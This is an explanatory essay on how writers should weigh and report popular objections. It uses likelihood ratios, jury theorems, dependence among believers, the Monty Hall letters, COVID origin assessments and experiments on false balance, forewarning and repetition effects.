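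American intelligence agencies are more divided. According to a January 2025 memo described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory-related origin. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural one. The CIA had only low confidence in its judgment. CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025) explains that this suggests the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The CIA's change of position didn't come from new intelligence. According to NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026), virologists who study the question are much less divided, and many consider the evidence for an animal origin overwhelming.

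Likelihood ratios help explain why informed people took both possibilities seriously. The outbreak began in Wuhan, which has a major coronavirus laboratory. A leak from that laboratory would probably have started an outbreak there, whereas an animal virus might have emerged in many places. If an animal virus were equally likely to emerge in any of twenty cities, the ratio in favour of a leak would be about 20. That number is only an illustration, but the location was some evidence for a leak from the start.

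The early cases also clustered around a market that sold live wildlife. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the main studies of the market, told NPR in 2022 that the chance of this being a coincidence after a laboratory leak was 1 in 10,000. If he is right, the cluster easily outweighs the laboratory's location as evidence. WHO's advisers agreed that the market had played a significant part in early transmission but thought that an infected person might have brought the virus there. If a crowded market could amplify an outbreak from any source, the cluster is less surprising under the laboratory hypothesis, and its ratio is much lower.

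Missing evidence needs the same treatment. The *Los Angeles Times* column argues that no scientific evidence for a leak has ever emerged. That would count heavily against a leak if investigators had seen the laboratories' records, but they haven't, so it counts for much less. Likewise, the failure to find an infected animal at the market is weak evidence against an animal origin, because nobody has fully investigated the farms and traders that supplied the market.

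### What defenders of the practice answer

Supporters of the practice, such as Schmid and colleagues, can reply that avoiding false balance doesn't require anyone to stop voicing a view. This defends the principle, but people haven't always followed it. In the partisan newsletter article *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart complains that people who suggested a laboratory origin "got labeled, fact-checked and, on some platforms, banned." A writer can correct readers' impression of how well supported a claim is without asking for its supporters to be banned.

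Virologists also deny that they refused to consider the idea. *Virology under the Microscope*, published in January 2023, describes most of them as open-minded and both origins as plausible. According to the *Los Angeles Times* column, the 2020 paper's writers suspected engineering at first, then changed their minds when they found the same features in other viruses. This is a good defence of their conclusion about engineering, but it doesn't justify rejecting every kind of laboratory accident in March 2020, two years before the main market studies appeared. Even if the virus did come from an animal, they didn't know enough at the time to rule out all such accidents.

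WHO's defenders point to the consequences of being wrong. The epidemiologist May Chu told Nature that the organisation tends to be conservative because it wants to avoid giving out information that later proves incorrect. That is a reason to delay announcing that a virus is airborne, but it applies equally to announcing that the virus isn't.

The two cases also can't show how often a dismissed objection turns out to be right. Critics remember them because experts overreached, just as the grandson remembers the smoker who lived to 95. Estimating the rate would require counting all dismissed objections, including the ones that stayed dismissed.

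The complaint about missing research has some support. Hart quotes a 2023 intelligence memo that listed the main gaps in knowledge about the virus's origin and recorded "No specific action planned" for the first two. The memo shows that officials were not pursuing those two gaps, but it doesn't show that the label "conspiracy theory" was the reason.

The complaint is therefore valid when people judge an objection to have failed before doing the checks. It doesn't justify presenting every objection as equal to the claim it attacks, because that would misinform readers about the many objections that have failed.

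### Wording that leaves room for revision

A revisable verdict names the version of the objection that it covers and gives a date. It also distinguishes what people have tested from what they haven't, and tells the reader what would change the answer. Both early statements could have met this standard with the evidence available at the time:

| What people were told in March 2020 | A version that the evidence allowed |
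|---|---|
| COVID-19 is not airborne. | "We think that close contact causes most infections. We don't yet know how much the virus also spreads through the air, so open windows where you can." |
| No laboratory-based scenario is plausible. | "We see no sign that anyone engineered this virus. The genome can't tell us whether a natural virus escaped from a laboratory." |

At the end of 2026, a short answer on the virus's origin could read:

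"Most published evidence favours an animal origin. A laboratory accident remains possible, partly because China has not released the records needed to check. Evidence that a laboratory in Wuhan held the virus or a very close relative before the outbreak would make an accident much more likely."

The last sentence follows the 2023 memo that Hart quotes, which described such a discovery as a significant factor in favour of a laboratory origin. The same standard applies to people who favour a leak. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the "true" origin of COVID-19, which the divided intelligence assessments don't support. When the *Daily Mail* reported that the CIA now said the virus "DID" come from a Chinese laboratory, Science Feedback's *Did CIA conclude SARS-CoV-2 came from Chinese lab* rated the headline misleading but didn't call the hypothesis false. It told readers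 that both possibilities were still under investigation.

A writer who changes a verdict should also announce the change, because people who have already read the page will miss a quiet edit unless they read it again. Peter Sandman, quoted in the *Nature* article, faulted WHO for being reluctant to change its mind about airborne spread and reluctant to tell people that it had.

These hedges are appropriate only where the checks leave some doubt. "Current evidence suggests that the Moon landings were real" would be a poor answer to someone who doubts the landings because of the Van Allen belts, because it implies that the next study might show otherwise. The writer can say that this objection has a false premise.

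## Whether an objection's popularity is evidence

People who defend a popular objection often point to how many others believe it, and ask how millions of people could all be wrong. A writer has to decide whether that number makes the objection more likely to be right and, if it doesn't, whether to report it anyway.

### The appeal to popularity

An appeal to popularity is an argument that a claim is true because many people believe it. One old argument for the existence of God takes this form. According to *The Common Consent Argument*, people now mostly mention it as an example of the bandwagon fallacy. It fails as a proof because everyone can be wrong at once. But a belief's popularity can still be weak evidence for it, and people often have good reason to rely on what others believe.

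The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives an everyday case. Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, imagines someone who thinks that the recycling collection is tomorrow, then sees that all the neighbours have put their bins out this morning. The sensible response is to put the bin out. Kelly gives two reasons for taking other people's beliefs seriously:

- They may have evidence or experience that you lack. Their beliefs then serve as a stand-in for it.
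- Even if you have all their evidence, you may have misjudged it. If nine people do the same sum and get an answer different from yours, you have probably made a mistake.

A crowd can also be right more often than someone better informed. On the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, a stuck contestant could poll the studio audience or phone the friend most likely to know. Kelly says polling the audience worked far better.

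According to Kelly, a belief's popularity is evidence for it when its truth is part of the best explanation for that popularity. Suppose ten people independently work on a difficult sum and all get 138. The best explanation is that 138 is correct, since ten separate mistakes would probably have produced different answers. But if one person did the sum and the other nine copied, the copying fully explains the agreement, so the nine copied answers add no evidence to the first.

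### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a result that shows how powerful numbers can be. A group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one answer is correct. His theorem, as set out in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), has two conditions:

1. Each voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%.
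2. The voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's success or failure doesn't change the chances of the others.

If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

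The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Adding more such voters makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

People who vote in secret can't influence one another's votes, but their judgments may still not be independent, because they may all have read the same misleading article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such shared influences as common causes. They usually make people right or wrong together, so even a huge crowd can be wrong.

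The theorem requires jurors to judge independently and each to be right more than half the time, but these conditions rarely hold together in real decisions. Jurors' judgments may be independent if we consider only cases with the same shared influences, such as trials in which every juror hears the same honest-looking witness. But if that witness is lying, most jurors will probably get the verdict wrong, so the second condition fails. A writer assessing a popular objection therefore has to ask what led people to believe it.

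### Believers who repeat a source

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone with no training in a subject should choose between experts who disagree. He objects to counting the experts on each side because a guru may have many followers who believe whatever the guru believes, and counting them as further support would count one opinion many times. Rumours have the same problem, because hearing a story from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four just passed it on.

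Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. Suppose that two people, X and Y, both believe a statement, H. The ratio for their two beliefs together is:

(probability that X believes H if H is true ÷ probability that X believes H if H is false)

multiplied by

(probability that Y agrees with X if H is true ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if H is false)

If Y is a blind follower, Y will agree with X whether H is true or false. Both probabilities for Y are 1, so Y multiplies the ratio by 1 and leaves it unchanged. The same is true if Y repeats only 80% of X's beliefs, with no tendency to repeat the true ones more often, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

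Y's agreement therefore counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, look for problems that X missed, and agree only after finding that those problems can be answered.

### Lackey's qualification

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that people dismiss dependent opinions too quickly. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's 2013 argument with a student, Chad, who copies a logic answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad checked Beth's reasoning before copying, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. It may be evidence even if he checked only that Beth was good at logic, because an outsider then has more reason to trust her. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous. She agrees that a student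 who copied without thinking would add no evidence.

Goldman already allows for people who examine a source's reasons, and his formula can also account for people who choose their sources carefully. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Beth is equally likely to be a good logician, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. Chad has some idea which she is, so he copies her 80% of the time if she is good and 40% of the time if she is poor.

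- If Beth's answer is right, there is a 64% chance that she is a good logician, so the chance that Chad copies her is about 66%.
- If her answer is wrong, there is only a 17% chance that she is a good logician, so the chance that Chad copies her is about 47%.

Chad never looked at the problem, but his agreement still has a ratio of about 1.4 (66 divided by 47). Beth's own answer has a ratio of about 2.3, so Chad adds less evidence than an independent student of unknown ability would have.

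In *When experts disagree*, David Coady says that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. The calculation about Chad partly supports Coady's objection, since someone can copy an answer and still provide evidence. But it doesn't make the followers' agreement evidence for the guru's views, because they would have believed him whether or not he was right.

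Barnett defends the usual view with a case in which nobody copies anybody. Dawn judges a chick's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge it by the way the chick walks. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method perfectly. Dawn thinks one chick is female, and the millions think it is male. Barnett concludes that an outsider should regard the two answers as equally likely, because once we know what one of the millions thinks, we can predict what the rest think. He defines complete dependence by this predictability, so it covers people who share a method as well as people who copy.

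### Working out what ten objectors add

Suppose again that an informed person is 95% confident in a claim, or odds of 19 to 1. Ten people object to it, and each objection, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against the claim. How much the ten objections together lower the person's confidence depends on how the objectors reached their view.

| How the ten reached their view | Combined ratio | Odds for the claim | Confidence left |
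|---|---|---|---|
| Nine copied the other one | 1.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| Nine heard it from the other one and checked it a little, adding a ratio of 1.1 each | 3.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| All ten reached it independently | 57.7 | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |

For ten independent objectors, the calculation divides the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 ten times, but if they copied one another, it divides by 1.5 only once. Whether the claim is still probably true can therefore depend on whether the ten people objected independently.

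This calculation is easy to misuse by counting only those who object. Suppose that 25 people examined the claim independently, and ten rejected it while 15 accepted it. If each acceptance is as strong as each rejection, ten acceptances cancel the ten rejections, and the other five raise the odds for the claim to about 144 to 1, or more than 99% confidence. A petition signed by the ten objectors would omit the people who read it and declined to sign.

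We also cannot treat millions of objectors as independent. Twenty independent objectors, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against a claim, would reduce 95% confidence in it to less than 1%. If we counted objectors this way, almost any objection with a large following would appear nearly certain to be right, including objections that contradict one another.

Real groups rarely fit one row of the table. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) imagine a patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have used the same test results, had similar training, or spoken to each other. A patient who knows only that they agree can't tell these possibilities apart, but they call for different calculations. The rule that independent evidence is better also has exceptions. If nobody knows how reliable an instrument is, repeated readings that agree can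 raise confidence in it, and sometimes this is worth more than a reading from a different instrument.

Pilditch and colleagues also argue that the standard methods break down even for a small social network, in which the people you hear from also talk to one another. Nobody can therefore work out an exact ratio for a belief that has spread through millions of conversations. The example of the ten objectors shows only how large the effect of copying can be. Readers are likely to miss this effect. Pilditch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people failed to see how much was redundant when several sources shared the same evidence. A writer who reports that "thousands of people have reached the same conclusion" encourages that mistake unless those people reached it independently.

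### The letters to Marilyn vos Savant

In September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a puzzle about a game show. The puzzle is now called the Monty Hall problem, after a game-show host. Mathematicians and *Parade* readers were still arguing about it the next summer, when *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) covered the dispute on the front page of the *New York Times*.

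*Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* reproduces the question. One of three doors has a car behind it, and the other two have goats. You pick door 1. The host, who knows what is behind every door, opens door 3 and shows you a goat. He then offers to let you switch to door 2. Should you switch?

Marilyn vos Savant said that the contestant in the Monty Hall problem should switch doors. Scientific American's *Let's make a deal* says that she received about 10,000 letters, most of which claimed that she was wrong. *Monty Hall Problem(draft)*, a draft article by the Wikipedia user SPACKlick, says that nearly 1,000 of the letter writers had PhDs. One writer, quoted in Today I Found Out's *The Story Behind the Most Heated, Controversial, and Downright Toxic Debate*, told her, "You blew it!" In another letter, included in *hall of shame*, a professional mathematician expressed concern about the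 public's lack of mathematical skills and asked her to confess her error.

She was right, and a list of the possible cases proves it. Assume that the host always opens a door you didn't pick, reveals a goat and offers the switch. You have picked door 1, and the car is equally likely to be behind any door.

| Where the car is | What the host opens | If you stay | If you switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | You win | You lose |
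| Door 2 | Door 3 | You lose | You win |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | You lose | You win |

Switching wins in two of the three equally likely cases, so its chance of success is 2/3.

Someone might object that the host has already opened door 3, which rules out the bottom row and leaves one win for each choice. But the two remaining rows are no longer equally likely. Imagine 300 games in which you pick door 1, with the car behind each door 100 times:

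- When the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other doors. If he chooses at random, he opens door 3 in 50 games.
- When the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, so he does it in all 100 games.
- When the car is behind door 3, he never opens it.

He opens door 3 in 150 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 100 of them, so the chance of winning by switching is still 2/3.

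According to Utah State University, the letter writers argued that two doors were left, so each had a 1/2 chance of hiding the car. This argument overlooks the effect of the host's knowledge. It would be correct if he didn't know where the car was and had revealed a goat by luck. He would then open door 3 in 50 of the 100 games with the car behind door 1 and in 50 of the 100 with the car behind door 2.

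The argument that two doors means a 1/2 chance ignores how the host chooses a door. One possible defence of the objectors is that the published question didn't explicitly say that the host always offers a switch, and if he offers it only to people who have picked the car, switching always loses. But their argument doesn't depend on this omission.

The letters show how thousands of people can make the same error without copying it from each other. Most of the writers presumably worked alone, but the puzzle led them to the same tempting shortcut, much as the people in Barnett's example all looked at how the chicken walked. The 5,000th letter with this argument added almost nothing to the first. Even the first was weak evidence against vos Savant, because many people would have made this argument whether or not she was right. Training protected people less than one might expect. Scientific American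 says that many professional mathematicians and statisticians failed to grasp the answer even after seeing the solution. SPACKlick says that Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians in history, didn't accept it until he saw a computer simulation.

A reader who couldn't solve the puzzle could still reasonably take the letters seriously. Kelly discusses a group in which everyone happens to make the same mistake in a calculation. Each person's answer gives the others real but misleading evidence for the wrong result. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill gave such evidence less weight. He called other people's opinions "second-hand evidence", which should prompt a thinker to look for their reasons and weigh those instead. Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes too, so disagreement should still lower their confidence after they have examined the reasons.

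Kelly is right about someone who has examined an argument and merely finds it unconvincing. A reader who has seen the list of cases is in a better position, because the list proves the answer and helps to locate the mistake that produced the letters. By Kelly's test, the letters are then no longer a reason for doubt, since they can be explained well without assuming that vos Savant was wrong. The same goes for the question about monkeys, since misleading drawings of evolution help to explain why so many people ask it.

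### Expert agreement has to pass the same test

A defender of a popular objection may reply that citing expert consensus is also an appeal to popularity, and ask why the opinions of a few thousand scientists should count if those of millions of people don't.

Expert agreement is evidence only if the experts are reliable and at least partly independent. Goldman thinks outsiders can often presume some independence among scientists because scientists are supposed to criticise one another's work. But he warns that a bias may affect a whole field, and that researchers may exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. Shared education is another reason for caution. Kelly notes that when Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, attributed scientists' agreement partly to their common training, many readers concluded that the agreement was weaker evidence.

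A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Three independent specialists with a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125, more than twice that of the ten independent objectors above. Goldman wouldn't advise an outsider to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks the creationists depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement.

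The writer should apply the same standard to both groups. When nearly 1,000 people with PhDs tell a columnist that she is wrong, their agreement isn't an expert consensus in the useful sense, because having a PhD doesn't show that someone has checked the answer.

### Reasons to report popularity anyway

An objection's popularity can be worth reporting even when it doesn't support the objection, because readers will often meet the objection elsewhere. Someone who learns only that switching doors in the Monty Hall problem wins 2/3 of the time may later hear a friend insist that the chance is 1/2. It helps to know in advance that most people's first answer is 1/2 and that many mathematicians have made the same mistake. Knowing this may also make readers less embarrassed about having made it themselves.

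Popularity also affects policy, because people vote and act on what they believe. Suppose a town plans to add a chemical to its water supply, and 60% of voters think the chemical is poisonous even though good studies have found it safe. The 60% figure is a good predictor of whether the plan would survive a referendum, but it is almost no evidence about whether the water would be safe. An article about the plan should report the figure when it discusses the vote, not among the safety findings, where readers may mistake it for one of them.

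A popular belief may also reflect a real experience that people have explained wrongly. Kelly's point that beliefs can stand in for other people's experience applies here. If hundreds of residents near a new phone mast say it gives them headaches, and tests show it doesn't, they could still have headaches. A doctor would want to know whether the headaches began before the mast was switched on, whether other towns have similar rates, and what else has changed. Dismissing the complaint along with the explanation could leave the real cause undiscovered. But if the residents began to report headaches only after reading about the mast, the number of complaints is weaker evidence of a new problem.

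Sometimes people believe an objection because they distrust whoever denies it. Residents may reject a company's assurance that their water is safe because the company once hid a leak. Repeating the safety figures won't help much, since they come from the same company. A report on the objection is incomplete unless it explains where the distrust came from.

Mill thought that a widely held opinion has some presumption in its favour until someone identifies "some other real or possible cause for its prevalence". It is therefore useful to ask anyone who says that a popular objection has failed what made it popular, if not its being right. Possible causes include copying, a tempting mistake, a misread experience and distrust. Kelly adds that even an unconfirmed rival explanation can greatly weaken the evidence from an opinion's popularity, but only if the explanation is plausible. His example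 of an implausible one is Sigmund Freud's theory that belief in God comes from dissatisfaction with our own fathers.

Explaining why people believe an objection doesn't refute it. A company's past dishonesty may fully explain why residents think their water is unsafe, but the water could still be unsafe. The explanation means only that the number of believers no longer counts as evidence, so someone still has to test the water.

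## Deciding whether to mention the objection

A writer who has found that a popular objection fails still has to decide whether to mention it. Mentioning it may spread it, but leaving it out may mean readers are unprepared when someone else raises it. Psychologists have studied the harm of mentioning bad objections far more than the harm of ignoring them.

### What balanced articles do to readers

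In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article that presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. That belief statistically accounted for their lower certainty. Readers apparently inferred from the article what experts think and adjusted their own views to match.

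An article that argues against a link between vaccines and autism has to mention the link, so the experiment is better evidence about how to mention an objection than about whether to mention it.

Other early results were less consistent. Koehler describes a 2004 experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which quoting a scientist who disagreed did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers. In a 2012 experiment by Jensen and Hurley, reading two conflicting articles made people see more uncertainty about one issue and less about another.

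### Exact numbers don't fully protect readers

A defender of balance might say that these readers were misled only because nobody told them how many experts held each view. Koehler gave people those numbers and tested whether quotes still misled them.

In Koehler's main test, 393 people each saw one of four statements on which a panel of economists had voted. One was that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 93% of the economists agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Another was that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt the job prospects of low-skilled workers, and 38% agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed. Everyone saw the percentages. Some people also read a comment from one economist on each side, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments.

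The comments made people see less agreement among the economists on the statements that most of them accepted, but hardly changed how much agreement people saw on the statements that divided them. People who read the comments were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. One of the quoted dissenters barely disagreed with the 86% of the panel who supported letting taxis raise prices at busy times, calling it "probably a good policy".

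The effect was small and didn't appear on every measure. Koehler also asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, but the comments made no statistically significant difference to the answers. People can answer that question almost directly from the percentages, so the comments may have changed their general impression more than their numerical estimates.

Koehler found a similar pattern with films. People estimated a film's overall score from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews. When they also saw excerpts from the best and worst reviews, they distinguished acclaimed films from mediocre ones less sharply. The effect was largest when he asked people to rate each excerpt, which forced them to pay attention to it. He suspects the effect would be stronger in ordinary journalism, where quotes attract more attention than statistics.

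He offers several explanations but hasn't tested which is right. Readers may give too much weight to a comment that someone chose because it dissents. They may imagine two camps of experts and move towards a view halfway between them. Or the disagreement itself may make everything seem less certain. In The Narwhal's *We're easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows*, he attributes the effect to "crystallizing the view from either side in the form of a single person".

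These findings concern experts who visibly disagree, and they don't show that every admission of uncertainty is harmful. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) considered 48 experiments and described the evidence on uncertainty in general as apparently mixed.

### Why a weight-of-evidence statement seemed to work better elsewhere

Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021) reached a more encouraging result on climate change. In three experiments, they showed people contrarian views, either alone or paired with the consensus view. Both versions lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But the estimates did not drop among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their beliefs and estimates rose. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced'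 Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the two researchers recommend such statements to convey the consensus while still "allowing for fringe voices to be heard".

The order of presentation probably doesn't explain why Koehler's numbers helped less. He put the percentages before the comments for some people and after them for others, and the order didn't affect how much agreement they perceived.

A likelier explanation is that the experiments asked different questions. Imundo and Rapp asked whether a statement could undo the damage from contrarian views. Koehler's comparison group also saw the percentages, so he was asking whether people would have done better with the numbers alone. Both can be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers start out thinking 70% of experts agree:

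| What they read | Their estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| One expert from each side | 60% |
| One expert from each side, plus a weight-of-evidence statement | 80% |
| The statement alone | 90% |

The statement more than makes up for the damage, since 80% is above the starting point, but the quotes still lower the result from 90% to 80%.

Other research fits this account. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies* (2016), which Dunwoody co-wrote, concludes that weight-of-evidence reporting can reduce "some of" the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. In *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), Logemann and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 207 Americans read about the scientific consensus on climate change and some then saw a misleading petition against it. Dolan (2025) reports in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* that the petition significantly lowered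 these participants' estimates of the consensus, even though they had just read about it.

The studies also differ in topic and format. People already know something about climate change, whereas Koehler chose unnamed films and economic questions on which few people have strong views. He also gave his figures in a table, which may be less striking than a sentence. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. A writer who has to quote an objector should include a weight-of-evidence statement, but describing the objection without a matched pair of quotes is probably safer.

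### Outnumbering, forewarning and rebuttal

Television producers can't easily drop the quotes, because a discussion programme consists of people talking. Schmid and colleagues tested alternatives in three experiments with 887 people, most of them German university students. Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television debate in which a speaker attacked the vaccine's safety and the honesty of health authorities.

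The researchers varied three things:

- Outnumbering: the panel had either three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, or five supporters and one opponent.
- Forewarning: before the debate, some students read an explanation of false balance. Others read a neutral text about data protection.
- Rebuttal: a supporter of vaccination either answered the attack or stayed silent.

The debate reduced support for the vaccine in all three experiments. Outnumbering the opponent five to one did not reliably prevent the drop. Results from the first experiment, with only 101 students, suggested that it might help when someone also rebutted the attack, but neither of the larger experiments confirmed this. Outnumbering failed even in the third experiment, where every guest spoke.

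Rebuttal and forewarning did better. The table shows the partial eta squared for each measure, which is the share of variation in students' changes of view that the measure explained after setting aside variation due to the other measures.

| What the students reported | Rebuttal, experiment 2 | Rebuttal, experiment 3 | Forewarning, experiment 2 | Forewarning, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
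| General attitude to the vaccine | 5.9% | 11.6% | 1.9% | 0.3% (not significant) |
| Intention to get it | 7.8% | 12.9% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Confidence in its safety and in the authorities | 10.8% | 15.4% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

Forewarning had a small effect, and the third experiment didn't confirm its benefit for general attitudes. Rebuttal had a larger effect on every outcome. Forewarning worked about equally well whether or not anyone rebutted the attack, so it is useful when a producer can't be sure a guest will answer well.

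A five-to-one majority is only 83%, which conveys consensus weakly, and the five supporters all worked for the same agency, so viewers had reason not to treat their opinions as independent. Schmid and colleagues doubt that either point explains the failure, because other research has found that people are swayed by a four-to-one majority and by several sources that all relied on the same original source. The experiments also used a fictitious disease and well-educated viewers, so forewarning might work differently with a real vaccine or a broader audience.

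Similar warnings have had mixed results on climate change. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports an experiment in which 714 Americans estimated what share of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Those who had read nothing beforehand estimated 68.9% on average. Reading a falsely balanced news article lowered this to 63.5%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The article had no significant effect on people's other views about climate.

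Some people first read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Their average after the balanced article was 70.0%, so the warning cancelled the damage. Cook and colleagues call such advance warnings "inoculation", by analogy with a vaccine that exposes people to a weakened virus. People who instead first read about the 97% consensus averaged 86.1%.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a larger test, found no evidence that any of six kinds of inoculation raised belief in climate change, its human causes or its harms. Participants' average belief was already about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it had little room to rise. Still, a writer shouldn't expect a warning to change what people believe about the subject itself, even if it improves their estimate of what experts think.

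### A platform is evidence too

In *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that an invitation to speak, for instance at a university, is itself evidence that the speaker is worth hearing. On this view, it isn't foolish to think better of a claim because someone put it on television. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of someone's evidence or judgment rather than about the subject itself. A rebuttal answers the speaker's arguments but doesn't remove the evidence the invitation provides. Students who watch a biologist win a debate against a creationist may still conclude that their university considers evolution debatable.

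How strongly a quoted dissenter suggests a real dispute depends on how the editor decides when to quote one. Suppose an editor quotes a dissenter in 90% of stories about disputed questions and 30% of stories about settled ones. Seeing a dissenter then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a real dispute. If the editor quotes a dissenter in 90% of both kinds of story, the ratio is 1, and the quote is no evidence of a dispute. Readers usually don't know which kind of editor chose the quote. Explaining false balance helps because it tells them that some editors quote a dissenter whether or not experts disagree.

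Levy's argument is a reason not to give an objector a platform. It has much less force against describing an objection and rejecting it, because nobody has vouched for the objector. Readers may still infer that the objection was worth answering, so writers can use a phrase such as "people often ask" to show that they are answering it because it is popular.

### Forewarning can protect falsehoods

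A warning that prepares people to resist bad arguments can also make them resist good ones. In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby describes speakers who make a claim and add that other people will deny it. Listeners who trust the speaker then expect the denial, so hearing it does little to change their minds. Begby thinks this response can be reasonable, given whom they trust.

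The tactic works for either side. A health agency can warn parents that they will hear frightening stories about a vaccine. A campaigner can tell the same parents, "Doctors will say it's safe, because that's what they're paid to say." Parents who believe the campaigner expect doctors to call the vaccine safe whether it is or not, so the doctors' assurance gives them almost no evidence that it is safe (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

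In their experiments, Schmid and colleagues warned viewers about false balance in general, without saying whether the coming debate was an example. Such a warning is easy to reuse, but viewers could also apply it to a debate in which both sides have good evidence. The experiments didn't test that, because every debate included someone spreading misinformation. If a broadcaster had shown the same warning before a March 2020 debate about whether COVID-19 was airborne, viewers might have discounted the scientists who turned out to be right.

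In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, the warning about staged debates reduced trust in contrarian scientists without reducing trust in climate scientists. That result is reassuring for this one case, but it doesn't show what happens when a contrarian raises a valid objection.

A writer can limit the problem by including something readers can check. If the writer says only "People will tell you otherwise, but don't listen," readers have to take the claim on trust. If the writer says "People will tell you that the astronauts' photographs show no stars, but try photographing stars from beside a floodlit football pitch," readers can confirm the point for themselves.

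### Repetition and the backfire effect

Mentioning an objection also makes it more familiar, and people tend to judge familiar claims as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Northwestern University's summary of Imundo and Rapp's work, Rapp says people think anything they can easily recall is likely to be true.

In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeating a claim makes people believe it more even when it contradicts what they already believe. They showed American participants claims for eight seconds each. After a 15-minute break, participants rated how true those claims and some new ones were, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

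The main analyses of the two experiments covered 47 and 110 people who accepted climate science. In the larger experiment, they rated sceptical claims 3.18 on average when the claims were new to them and 3.78 when they had seen them before. Even the 36 people most alarmed about climate change rated sceptical claims higher if they had seen them before, at 3.50 against 2.97. The researchers advise communicators not to repeat false information. They also recommend repeating what is true, because repetition raised the ratings of claims that agreed with climate science too.

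That advice goes beyond what the experiments showed. Participants saw each claim without any comment on whether it was right, so the results don't show what happens when the same sentence says whether the claim is right. In the smaller experiment, half the sceptical claims were true, so a higher rating wasn't always a mistake. Jiang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which warnings that some claims were false weakened the effect but didn't remove it. A writer can reasonably state a failed objection once, near the statement that it's wrong, and keep it out of headlines and summaries, where people may see only the claim.

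A stronger fear is the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. The best-known example is a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, which Cook and colleagues describe in their introduction. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 war became more likely to believe that it had them.

Later researchers have mostly failed to replicate the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose polarised topics on which backfire seemed likely, and no correction produced it. Even Cook and colleagues, who treated the effect as established in 2017, didn't reproduce an earlier finding that information about the climate consensus made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of the science.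 They couldn't say why the results differed.

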